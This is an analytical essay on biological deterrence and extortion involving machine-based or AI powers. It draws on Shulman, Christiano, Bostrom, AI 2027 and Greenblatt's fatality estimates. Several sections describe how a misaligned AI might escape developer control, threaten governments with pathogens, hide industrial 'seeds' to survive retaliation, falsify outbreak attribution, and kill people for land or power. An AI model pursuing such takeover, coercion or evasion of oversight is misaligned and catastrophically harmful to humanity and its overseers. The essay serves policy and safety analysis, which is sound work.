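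On 9 March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, which calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can cross them.

The United States has changed its position more than any other country. In 2019 its National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to design and build mirror cells, according to CRS (2025), the research service of the US Congress. In a policy of 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful. A footnote in the policy counts creating mirror organisms as this kind of research.

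The policy controls federal funding and is not a general ban. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that no government has yet banned mirror life research by law.

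The policy also makes some international cooperation harder by barring federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which the Chinese article takes to include China. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends engaging with China first, because work by allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. According to Homeland Security News Wire, RAND's researchers also worry that somebody might pursue mirror life because they mistakenly believe it would make a controllable weapon.

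### What stake would a machine-based power have in the biosphere?

A power that has to feed millions of people, whether because it needs their work or because it values them, has a considerable stake in the biosphere (all living things and the places they live). Its people may also care about forests and animals for their own sake. A power that needed only a thousand people could feed them from factories even if it lost its fields.

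Even robots would at first depend on a few living things. Aircraft and heavy lorries need natural rubber for their tyres, and nearly all of it comes from one species of tree. Leaf blight helped ruin Henry Ford's attempt to grow that tree on plantations in Brazil. Smelters that turn quartz into silicon, the raw material of computer chips, often use wood chips and charcoal. A self-sufficient AI could probably find substitutes for these, but it would need them ready before disease killed the trees.

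Ecosystems also keep the physical environment fairly stable. Plant roots hold soil that would otherwise wash into reservoirs and reduce the output of hydroelectric dams, and dead forests burn. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly half as much as the air, and would release much of it if they died and rotted or burned. Machines could tolerate heat, smoke and dust better than people can, but cooling would cost more and solar panels would produce less. The damage might hardly affect data centres and factories that ran on nuclear power in a dry, stable place.

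An AI faction might also want to study life. Billions of years of evolution have produced working molecules and materials that nobody has catalogued, and extinction destroys that information. This interest would give ecosystems only limited protection, since a faction could keep seeds, frozen tissue and genetic sequences without preserving forests. A faction that wanted the land and sunlight for itself might instead see the biosphere as an obstacle.

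These differences matter most for diseases that nobody could stop once they were released. A power with its own food factories might use a crop disease against an enemy and accept the loss of its own fields, particularly if resistant varieties could restore them later. There might be no such recovery from mirror bacteria, so a power that was unsure which living things it would need in twenty years would have a strong reason not to release the bacteria, even if it did not care about life.

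The two scientists writing in Think Global Health find it hard to imagine anyone choosing mirror bacteria as a weapon, because the harm would be indiscriminate. They make an exception for extremists who want to cause as much harm as possible. A self-sufficient AI faction indifferent to life would be another exception, but it might hesitate if its machines were partly biological, since it could not be sure that bacteria spreading and evolving everywhere would not harm them.

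## Can biological attack be deterred when only one side can fall ill?

A machine-based power that neither needed nor valued living people would have no reason to fear a disease spreading back to its own side, so only fear of retaliation could deter it from releasing one. Nuclear powers have relied on that fear for decades, but they have always been able to threaten each other's people.

### A condition for deterrence

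An attack is unattractive if the attacker expects to gain less from it than it expects to lose:

*G < bV + rC*

G is the attacker's gain from the attack. The attacker expects to lose a share b of its own living population, which it values at V because it either needs those people or cares about them. The chance that the victim attributes the attack and retaliates in another domain is r, and C is the attacker's loss from that retaliation. G, V and C are in the same arbitrary units.

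Suppose a state could gain 25 from a biological attack. It expects the disease to kill 30% of its own people, whom it values at 100 in total, for a loss of 30. It also expects a 50% chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 40, which adds 20. The total expected loss of 50 is twice the gain, so the state holds back. If a power put no value on its living population, it would expect to lose only 20, and the attack would be worthwhile. Its potential victims could restore deterrence by raising the chance of retaliation above 62.5%, because 62.5% of 40 is 25.

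| The attacker's situation | Gain | Expected blowback | Expected retaliation | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It values its people and cannot protect them | 25 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | Yes, 50 against 25 |
| It values its people and has protected nearly all of them | 25 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | No, 22 against 25 |
| It puts no value on living people | 25 | 0 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | No, 20 against 25 |
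| The same, but retaliation is more likely | 25 | 0 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | Yes, 28 against 25 |
| The same, but retaliation is certain and does little damage | 25 | 0 | 1 × 15 = 15 | No, 15 against 25 |
| The same as the third row, but the victims are well protected | 15 | 0 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | Yes, 20 against 15 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the table only illustrates how they interact. A state that valued its people but could vaccinate or shelter all but a few of them would have little fear of blowback, and would be nearly as free to attack as a power that did not value them at all. The fifth row is the worst for the victims, because no improvement in attribution would help them if the attacker had little to lose.

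The model leaves out law, moral revulsion and any concern the attacker has for people outside its own population. It treats retaliation as independent of the attack, although a disease that killed the victim's scientists and soldiers would make both attribution and retaliation less likely. It assumes that the attacker cares only about average outcomes, but a cautious power might refuse any real risk of losing all its data centres, and a power already losing a war might gamble. It also assumes that the attacker could otherwise live in peace, but an attacker that expected its enemy to strike soon would have more to gain from striking first.

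### Can people copy an AI's strategy?

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines a hopeful argument about a longer contest between people and AI. Suppose that AI systems whose goals conflict with people's control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. Whatever strategy the AI systems used to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with the same resources could perhaps use a similar one and gain about as much. If so, people would end up with roughly 99% of the influence.

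Human fragility is one of several reasons Christiano gives for doubting this. A disease could kill the people who control the 99% without harming the AI, and they could not infect it back. But machines depend on infrastructure of their own, as he acknowledges, so people could respond to a disease by bombing power stations, since a matching strategy does not have to use the same weapon. Fragility therefore upsets the balance only if killing people is easier than stopping machines.

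At present, people could probably stop the machines more easily than the machines could stop them. Governments have missiles and can find the largest data centres, while nobody has shown that an AI can start a pandemic by itself. But even with equally good weapons, the two sides would not have the same amount to lose. An AI faction that rebuilt its factories after a war might have lost nothing it cared about, while people who won the same war after half of them had died would have lost much of what they were fighting for. People also could not carry out a matching strategy if they died first.

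### How much leverage would a disease give an AI?

*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how an AI might use biological weapons. Shulman, who researches advanced AI, argued that an AI trying to seize power early would have great intelligence but very little equipment, so it would favour weapons that depend mostly on knowledge. Nuclear weapons require uranium mines and centrifuges, while biological weapons need less equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. Shulman expects that an AI far surpassing human scientists would be much better at designing them than the Soviet programme was.

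Shulman thinks governments would have to treat an AI that could kill most of humanity more like a nuclear superpower than a criminal. The obvious response to a misbehaving AI is to destroy the server farms it runs on, but a government might hesitate if the AI had shown that it could kill most of the country's citizens in return.

Patel objected that a government should prefer even the death of most of its people to losing all power to an AI, since the AI would be making threats in order to take over. Shulman replied that the choice would be less clear, because the government could give way and hope to catch up later instead of risking near-certain death now. The AI might also promise to treat people well, and the government could not tell whether the promise was sincere. He thought the threat would not be enough for the AI to take over the world, but could deter an attack while it built robots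 and factories that could survive without people.

An AI might also reward surrender. Shulman describes one that has released a slow disease and offers treatment only to those who surrender. Governments that had agreed to resist together would see neighbours who gave in recover. The AI could also offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind in AI, in return for sites for its own server farms. If one country accepted, the others would have less to gain from refusing.

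The most demanding assumption in Shulman's scenario is that AI systems have already become far better than people at science and have escaped their developers' control. He also thinks such an AI might do better to wait, because people might build it a robot army without realising whom the robots would obey. A biological threat would be most useful to an AI that could not safely wait, perhaps because it might be discovered or replaced by a newer model.

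Shulman doubts that the threat of mutual destruction would deter such an AI as well as it deters governments. Developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems during training, so he expects this process to favor goals that put little weight on any one copy's survival. An AI faction might be satisfied as long as some copies survived with the means to rebuild. He imagines an industrial "seed", a remote site with enough equipment to make tools that make more tools, and so on until an industrial economy has regrown. A faction with several hidden seeds could use weapons of mass destruction, survive the retaliation and rebuild.

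A seed would have to make new parts faster than its old ones wore out, including the parts of its own chip factory. Shulman calls this an extreme technological demand, and says that with current technology the site would have to be very large, which would make it hard to hide. A seed would need the self-sufficiency Cotra describes, but on a smaller scale, so seeds would probably come later than a self-sufficient AI spread across the world.

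An AI that is indifferent to losing individual copies of itself may also still be vulnerable to threats, just as a general who does not care about any particular tank may be very anxious not to lose all of them. If the AI wanted to influence the future, starting again from one remote site would set it back years, and its surviving enemies could use that time to look for it. Seeds would reduce C in the model, perhaps below the point where retaliation deters, but not to zero.

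### Safe first strikes

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate afterwards. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how the superpowers achieved this with nuclear weapons. By the mid-1960s each had forces that could survive a surprise attack, and many strategists believe this made the Cold War more stable. Submarines were especially useful because an attacker could not expect to find them all. The United States also briefly kept some bombers in the air at all times, but this was expensive and made an accident more likely. A large enough force of missiles in hardened silos might survive an attack, but it could also threaten the other side's weapons.

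Before either side had secure forces, American plans leaned much more towards striking Soviet nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have survived almost unharmed, or might at least have believed so, and the other would have been destroyed. Each side might then have attacked because it feared the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war. Bostrom calls this situation a "safe first strike".

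Immunity to disease can create a similar fear. People who knew that a machine-based power could safely release a pathogen would have a reason to destroy its data centres first. The power might foresee this and release the pathogen sooner. In the model, suppose the power has an even chance of losing infrastructure worth 40. An attack that prevented this loss would gain it another 20, raising the total gain from 25 to 45. A state that feared blowback would still hold back, because it would expect to lose 50 by attacking. A power that put no value on living people would have an even stronger reason to attack.

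Disease would be a poor first strike by itself, though. An epidemic would leave the enemy's missiles intact and, as RAND's 79-day estimate suggests, could take weeks to disable the people who operate them. A nuclear first strike is meant to destroy the enemy's weapons within minutes or hours. Submarine crews already at sea might not catch the disease. The victims could still retaliate if they noticed the outbreak early and knew who had caused it.

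This might not last. Shulman suggests that AI could become good enough at interpreting sensor data to find hidden submarines and the lorries that carry mobile missiles. A machine-based power could then destroy those weapons by ordinary means and use disease against the population, which would be much closer to Bostrom's case. Until then, the human side might be more tempted to strike first, because bombs work immediately and data centres cannot move.

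### Extortion

A machine-based power could gain concessions from a government without releasing a disease, by threatening to use it on the government's people, forests or wildlife. Concern for living things makes a government less likely to start a biological war, but easier to blackmail.

Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, modelled threats as a game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. Most threats are somewhat implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. Even an unlikely threat gives the victim a reason to comply if conceding would hurt it less than the expected harm from resisting, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the damage.

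Suppose an AI faction threatens a government with a disease that would kill 10 million of its citizens, and the government thinks there is only a 10% chance that the faction would release it. Refusing would lead to a million deaths on average. Many governments would hand over money, electricity or even a data centre to avoid that risk, although they thought the threat was probably empty.

A threat that is only half believed can extract some concessions but not everything. The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* retells Ellsberg's story of a bank robber who threatens to blow up himself and the teller. The teller hands over some cash, but refuses when the robber notices more money and demands that too. To get the rest, the robber has to make the threat more convincing.

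Ellsberg describes four ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can make it impossible to back down, or arrange to lose something valuable if it does. It can leave the victim unsure which action would be rational for it, or it can seem irrational, which is easiest if it really is. An AI faction might try to bind itself by giving control of the weapon to a program that it could not stop, though people would need some way to check that it had done so. Leaving its victims unsure might be easier. Governments have some experience of how other governments behave under pressure but none of how an independent AI would, and they would find it hard to rule out that the AI had a use for an apparently pointless massacre.

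Demonstrating the weapon would make the threat more believable, but would also warn everyone else and give scientists something to study. The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener, as long as the other side believes it. An AI faction that still needed human workers could therefore gain something by threatening to kill them.

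Giving in does not remove the threat, because the extortionist still has the disease. It has also learned that the victim takes the threat seriously, and it can demand something else later. A government might make ten concessions, each doing slightly less harm than it expected from refusing, and end up with almost ten times that harm in total. Other powers might notice and make threats of their own. If the concessions included chips or robots, they would also help the AI become less dependent on people, which would make its next threat more credible.

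Nobody has tested whether refusing demands deters biological threats, and the evidence from kidnapping is mixed. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated in 2016 that concessions to terrorist kidnappers encouraged 64–87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. But a 2017 report by New America, an American think tank, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens whom militants took hostage. Kidnappers can look for victims from countries that pay, whereas an AI faction that threatened everyone would have no other targets, so a firm refusal might be more effective against it, or might provoke it.

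### Could strikes on data centres deter an AI?

An enemy without people still has assets that can be destroyed. Shulman accepts that large server farms are identifiable and vulnerable in the early stages of a takeover, and thinks an AI would therefore try to stay hidden. If an AI could not run without a few dozen large sites, C would be high, and a credible threat to those sites might be the best deterrent.

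The AI might survive the destruction of the sites, because storage is cheap and a faction could keep copies of itself on hard disks around the world. But a stored copy needs processors to run. Shulman gives the example of a model that takes up 80 terabytes. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so holding the whole model in that memory would take 500 to 1,000 chips. Smaller models can keep many of a large model's abilities, especially for a narrow job such as controlling a weapon, so some of the AI's forces might keep fighting after the main sites were destroyed.

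The threat also has to be believable, and a government might have several reasons not to carry it out. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers might use the same data centres or draw power from the same grid. Scientists might need the computers to develop a vaccine. Some of the sites might be in a country with nuclear weapons, which could treat an attack on them as an attack on itself. And if the AI could release a second disease, it could threaten to do so if the government retaliated for the first.

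Governments could make their threat to retaliate more credible by preparing in peacetime. A country that could run its hospitals and water supply without the large data centres would lose less by destroying them. It could also agree with other countries in advance on what evidence would justify a strike. Too much preparation would be dangerous, however, because it would look very much like preparation for a first strike.

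C would probably fall over time as a power spread its servers out, buried some of them and built its own power stations, and eventually it might have seeds. Its robots would also replace human workers, so V would fall too if the power had no concern for those workers. The two terms that restrain an attacker could therefore shrink together. Retaliation would remain more effective against a small elite than against an AI faction, since the elite's members would fear for their own lives.

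### Attribution and refusing to bargain

American officials hope to deter biological attack by removing the attacker's anonymity. Their recent framework for deterring biological weapons includes AI-assisted attribution, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. In an essay in the NTI collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane propose a similar way to dissuade states: making national research more transparent, improving attribution and settling more clearly how countries would hold an attacker to account.

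A government's willingness to act matters as much as the laboratory work. In the model, r is the chance that investigators identify the attacker multiplied by the chance that a government then acts. If the first were 80% and the second 60%, r would be 0.48, well below the 0.625 needed to deter a power that put no value on living people. Even if investigators always identified the attacker, r would rise only to 0.6, so a government that wanted to deter such a power would also have to be more willing to act.

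Investigators would begin with many possible sources. Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* cites a count of at least 69 maximum-containment laboratories in operation, under construction or planned. According to a 2023 report she mentions, only one of the 27 countries with such laboratories had effective oversight of research that could also serve military purposes. She warns that repeated false accusations make governments less willing to respond to a real attack. An AI faction might not need a known laboratory of its own if it could hire or deceive people who worked in one.

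Relying on AI to attribute an attack creates a further problem when an AI is a suspect. Shulman's scenario begins with AI systems that have taken over the computers people use to supervise them. If the same systems analysed the outbreak, they could blame a rival country. Investigators would need at least some methods they could check without AI.

Extortion makes attribution easier, since the extortionist has to tell its victim what it wants. It might pretend to be a criminal gang, as Patel suggests an AI could do to obtain servers, but repeated demands for chips and electricity would give investigators a lead. In the model, an extortionist that put no value on living people and was certain of retaliation would lose 40 by carrying out a threat that gained it 25, so if it was rational, it would be bluffing. But its victims would not know the real numbers, and a 10% doubt that it was bluffing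 could be enough to make them give in.

A government could announce that it never gives in to biological threats. An extortionist that believed this would have nothing to gain from making a threat. But the policy is hard to keep to when millions of lives are at stake and the concession seems small. Victims can also use Ellsberg's first technique, so a government could try to bind itself in advance. In 1991 Italy passed a law allowing prosecutors to freeze the assets of kidnap victims' families to prevent them from paying a ransom. Kidnappings for ransom became much rarer afterwards, although better policing may be part of the reason.

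Refusing to give in to extortion works best if every possible victim does it. But if a victim had committed to refusing and the extortionist had committed to carrying out its threat, neither could back down, and the disease would kill people whom a small concession might have saved. Some researchers have suggested surrogate goals, which would make an AI act as though it cared about something unimportant so that extortionists would threaten that instead of people.

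### Protecting the hostages

A government can also reduce what an attacker gains, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Parthemore and Weber (2021) advocate this approach in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. They note that America's failures during COVID-19 might encourage hostile powers to use disease, but argue that technologies developed during the pandemic have made it easier to prevent mass harm. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency now describes a "denial defense" that would convince adversaries that a biological attack would bring no strategic advantage.

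This approach is particularly well suited to deterring a machine-based enemy, because it works even if the attacker has no people, expects to remain anonymous and does not care about losing data centres. In the model, defences that cut the attacker's gain from 25 to 15 would restore deterrence even if attribution did not improve. Such defences would also make extortion less profitable. If respirators and cleaner air cut the possible deaths from 10 million to 1 million, a threat that the government believed with 10% probability would mean 100,000 expected deaths instead of a million, giving it much less reason to pay.

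Defences are also easier to publicise than weapons. Koblentz objected that states had to hide their biological deterrents, but a government with 30 million respirators can show them to anybody.

Still, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, argue that denial is not enough by itself, partly because a state can hide its weapons work inside legitimate science and because the effects of an attack may be delayed or ambiguous. Denial also does little to protect wild animals and forests, so an enemy could still threaten them to coerce a government that cared about them.

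Some defences could alarm other countries. If a state gave its people a vaccine that no other country had, it would expect less blowback from a biological attack and move into the second row of the table. Its rivals might reasonably wonder why it wanted the vaccine. Sharing vaccines would ease the suspicion, and cleaner indoor air should cause less of it, since a building's ventilation protects foreigners and citizens equally well.

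### The attacker's need for workers

In the model, dependence on human workers restores V even for an AI faction that doesn't care about them. Shulman expects biological leverage to be most useful in the early stages, when the AI has few robots and the servers it needs are easy to bomb, but this dependence would make the leverage least credible then.

A government might dismiss an early AI's threat to kill everyone, but it would have less reason to dismiss a threat against a single country. An AI that depended on Taiwan's chip workers and Chile's miners might need almost nobody in most other countries, and it could threaten those other countries first. The threat would be more credible if the disease did not spread between people, or if the AI could shelter the workers it needed. In the model, sheltering the workforce makes b small, so a faction could depend heavily on a few thousand technicians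 and still expect to lose very few.

Technicians who learned that an AI had threatened their families could also stop repairing its servers or turn off the power, without waiting for a government to authorise an air strike. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to hide its intentions until it no longer needed human workers. Keeping people in essential jobs may therefore delay threats, but a long period without them would be poor evidence that an AI did not intend to make any.

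## Why would two machine-based powers release disease at all?

Disease seems useless as a weapon between two machine-based powers. If both sides ran their factories and armies on machines, a pathogen could infect everybody in both territories without damaging the chips, power stations or drones, so the side that released it would be no closer to winning.

Two machine-based powers would have reason to release disease only if people still mattered to their conflict. A rival might need people's labour, care about them or rely on their support, or people might occupy land that both powers want. No machine-based power exists, so this section relies on arguments about motives and a few written scenarios.

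### A rival's workers

Attacking workers with disease would give a power an advantage only if its rival had automated less. Suppose one power needs a thousand technicians and has sheltered them all, while its rival needs a million people spread across mines, ports and substations. A disease that left a third of those people unable to work could stall the rival's repairs and its supply of chips. If the two powers depended equally on people, a contagious disease would probably harm both about equally.

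Trade would weaken the motive too, since both powers might buy from the same mines and chip factories. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this restraint could disappear. In it, automation lets countries produce so much at home that each comes to see the others as expendable and expects them to see it the same way.

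Disease would also work slowly. An epidemic takes weeks to disable a workforce, and a data centre can run for months with few repairs, whereas bombing a substation would have an immediate effect. The attacker would need a war long enough for broken machines to pile up, and a rival that could not guide healthy replacements through the repairs. Disease would be most tempting in a long stalemate, to a power that expected its rival to finish automating soon and no longer need human workers.

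### A rival that cares about people

A self-sufficient power could still be vulnerable if it cares about people. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AI systems compete. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have goals that conflict with people's, while Elara-3 serves the United States. Agent-4 helps terrorist groups start making biological weapons, but it and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they propose a deal. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything, so it accepts a quarter of the resources of space and leaves the rest to the other two.

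Nobody releases a disease in this scenario. The threat works because Elara-3 cares about people and its opponents do not. Two powers indifferent to people could not coerce each other this way, and two powers that both cared would each have people to lose, much as nuclear powers do now. The three AIs design a fourth to enforce the deal, and governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power until that system is ready.

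Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, comments that these events feel a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs. The exercises show what human players expect AI systems to do, which is weak evidence of what the systems would do.

Threats can also fail. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies become able to mine and manufacture without outside help, and end up at war with governments. One company secretly prepares a pathogen, along with a vaccine for its own staff. When a government attacks another company, the company with the pathogen releases it and tries to trade the vaccine for its own safety. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

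The company gave up its strongest offer, which was to spare everyone, when it released the disease before bargaining. It was also fighting human governments. The company resembles the small elite with robots, so we can learn little from its story about two AI factions, but it illustrates how a private vaccine could make an elite reckless.

### A rival's human allies

People can help a machine-based power in ways other than repairing its equipment. Governments can give it land, electricity and legal protection, and can seize computers for it. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Elara-3 overtakes more capable rivals largely because the United States gives it far more computing power. An enemy might want to kill the people who provide this support, or frighten them into withdrawing it.

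Such an attack would have to hurt the rival's supporters much more than the attacker's own. The attacker would also have to stay anonymous, because otherwise undecided governments would have a strong reason to join the other side. Persuasion is usually safer. Agent-4 gets more than a dozen countries to use it by offering their governments military and technological help and encouraging their distrust of the United States. This would have been much harder if those governments had caught it killing their citizens.

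In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that an AI that temporarily needs human allies may gain by killing fewer people.

### People as a third party

The best-known fictional release is in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race to build better AI, and each ends up with a system that has goals of its own. The two systems secretly agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they persuade both governments to adopt a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone. Its robot economy fills the industrial zones set aside for it and large parts of the ocean, then expands around people for about three months. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an impediment, and kills most of them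 with biological weapons and the survivors with drones.

In AI 2027, the two AIs settle their differences before anyone releases a disease. Peace between machine-based powers may therefore be dangerous for people, because neither power still needs human allies against the other. Elara-3's deal left Earth to people because one of the parties cared about them, but neither party in AI 2027 did.

This motive requires that neither power needs or values people, that the powers can agree on how to share what people leave behind, and that people are enough of an obstacle to be worth killing. The last condition is the most doubtful, because Consensus-1 already controls governments and the media and hardly anyone resists it. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has argued that people might still build a competing AI, and that killing them would be easier than watching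 them all. Another participant in the same online debate replied that an advanced machine economy could supply several AI guards for every person.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario makes death by disease look far too certain, because if AI gave the world extraordinary powers within a few years, defenders would have them too. This objection is strong if an AI attacks early, while people still have AI systems they can trust, but weaker against Consensus-1, which runs the factories that would make the defences.

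Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they are not particularly attached to this scenario and compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The release in AI 2027 illustrates a motive but is not evidence that any AI would have it.

### Accidents and abandoned weapons

A power might keep biological weapons it never meant to use, perhaps as a bargaining chip against a rival that cared about people. Such weapons can kill by accident, as they did at Sverdlovsk. Automation could make some accidents less likely, since robots cannot catch a disease in a laboratory and infect people outside it. But a power indifferent to people would have little reason to pay for safety inspections, because a leak would not harm it. An enemy might also bomb a laboratory without knowing what was inside.

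Automated decisions could also lead to an accidental release. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of a war between states, leaders program "red lines" into their drone fleets. Each automatic counterattack crosses another red line, and the war escalates before anyone can stop it. These fleets carry no biological weapons, but if a power put a pathogen under the control of such a program to make its threats more credible, a false alarm could release it.

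Stockpiles can also outlast their owners. In 1988 the Soviet military buried tonnes of anthrax on an island in the Aral Sea. The Soviet Union broke up three years later, leaving the burial sites to Uzbekistan, and an American-funded team disinfected them in 2002. If an enemy destroyed an AI faction's servers, the faction's weapons could remain, and the records of their location might be lost with the servers. Many pathogens die without refrigeration, so the danger would often fade once the power failed, but anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades.

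In the AI Futures Project scenario, the United States uses mass surveillance after the deal to make sure that Agent-4 is not adding to its stockpile, but the scenario does not mention anyone destroying the weapons Agent-4 already has. Terrorist groups helped make those weapons and might keep some for their own purposes.

### Reasons to hold back

A machine-based power would often have better weapons than disease against another machine-based power. Shulman, in his interview with Patel, groups hacking with biological weapons as methods that depend more on knowledge than on equipment. A hacker who breaks into a rival's servers can shut them down or take them over, whereas a disease captures nothing. Disease would be the better choice only if the rival had protected its computers much better than its people. That is plausible, since an AI would probably secure its own computers first.

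Releasing a disease could also damage the attacker's reputation. Two powers that expect to keep dealing with each other need some reason to trust each other's promises. If one killed millions of people during negotiations, its later promises would be harder to believe, and every other power would have a reason to unite against it. If its rival cared about those people, the attacker would also lose the chance to trade their safety for concessions.

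*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that conflicting goals between powerful agents rarely lead to catastrophe. The agents usually come to benefit each other, avoid conflict or ignore each other. The essay is partly a reply to Bostrom's fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant, which implies that the owl will eat them.

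Two machine-based powers would have some reason to show restraint toward each other, because each could do the other serious damage. This is much less reassuring for people, who might have little power left by then. Two powers that ignored people could still kill them by accident or by taking the land that feeds them.

### How many people might die, and from what?

In his debate with Soares, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by keeping Earth habitable. He guessed that doing so might delay its expansion by about a month. But an AI at war with an equal could lose the war if its growth were delayed by even a few days, so it might seize resources that people needed or wreck the climate.

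Soares does not expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, two machine-based powers would not coexist for long, so most motives for using disease against a rival would have little time to matter.

Disease plays only a small part in Christiano's argument. He mentions that weak AI systems might carry out threats to make people back down, and those threats could include a pathogen. But he is mainly concerned that people would die because two powers were competing for the same planet.

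Two of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios also lead to near-extinction without a pathogen. In one, a war between states, the machines keep fighting as the people on both sides die. In the other, nobody intends to kill anyone, but solar panels become more profitable than farms, pollution that is harmless to machines increases, and most of the remaining people starve. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios for readers who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they do not estimate how likely any of them is. The scenarios show that such outcomes are conceivable, but the outcomes could still be very unlikely.

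Greenblatt gives numbers, though he calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. For all of the numbers, he assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power.

| Why people die | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes Earth uninhabitable or sweeps people aside | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
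| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | Many people, in about 8% of cases | 4% |
| Killing people helps the AI to take or keep power | About 25% of people on average, if industrial expansion has not caused extinction | 5% |
| All reasons together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

The figure in the first row would be much higher if Greenblatt did not expect AI systems to have some concern for people. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even very slight concern might save them. He puts the chance of such concern at about 85%, including cases where somebody else, possibly aliens, would reward the AI for sparing people. He allows a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that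 it would save them.

An AI's slight concern for people would protect them much less in a conflict between two powers. Greenblatt says this concern could fail to protect them if several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down. He also thinks it would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when sparing people might keep the AI from winning.

Some readers doubt that slight concern would help. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one argued that an AI with a slight wish to preserve Earth might still prefer an extra galaxy, just as someone who likes peaches far more than apples may never buy an apple. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices, and that even people with fairly utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another reader put the chance that an AI would care even a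 little at no more than 10–15%. Nobody can test these claims on today's systems, because none of them has ever had such a choice.

John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He calculates that about 89% of people would die on average after a takeover. That figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average.

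Levin thinks people would fight back long before the oceans boiled, so the AI would either lose or have to exterminate them. He also expects human defences to fail suddenly. During a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. He compares this to air accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

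Air accidents are a poor comparison for disease. Passengers are all in one place, but an epidemic reaches communities at different times and misses some. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, well between Levin's extremes. His argument is much stronger if an AI follows the disease with drones, as Consensus-1 does.

None of these estimates includes a figure for deaths from disease. Greenblatt sorts deaths by the AI's reason for causing them, and the release in AI 2027 would probably count as industrial expansion because Consensus-1 wanted the land. He mentions pandemics only when he argues that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them might benefit from a pandemic. If ten AI systems each had an independent 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is about 40%.

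### When a government stops needing its people

A machine-based power could also let people die of disease by no longer protecting them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after people mainly because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their rulers' hold on power. If AI did most of the work, governments would get their money from the companies that owned the machines, and would no longer earn a return on their citizens' education and welfare.

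Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty. A government that can sell oil does not need a healthy, educated population to tax. But resource wealth does not always lead to neglect. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had taken power in the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

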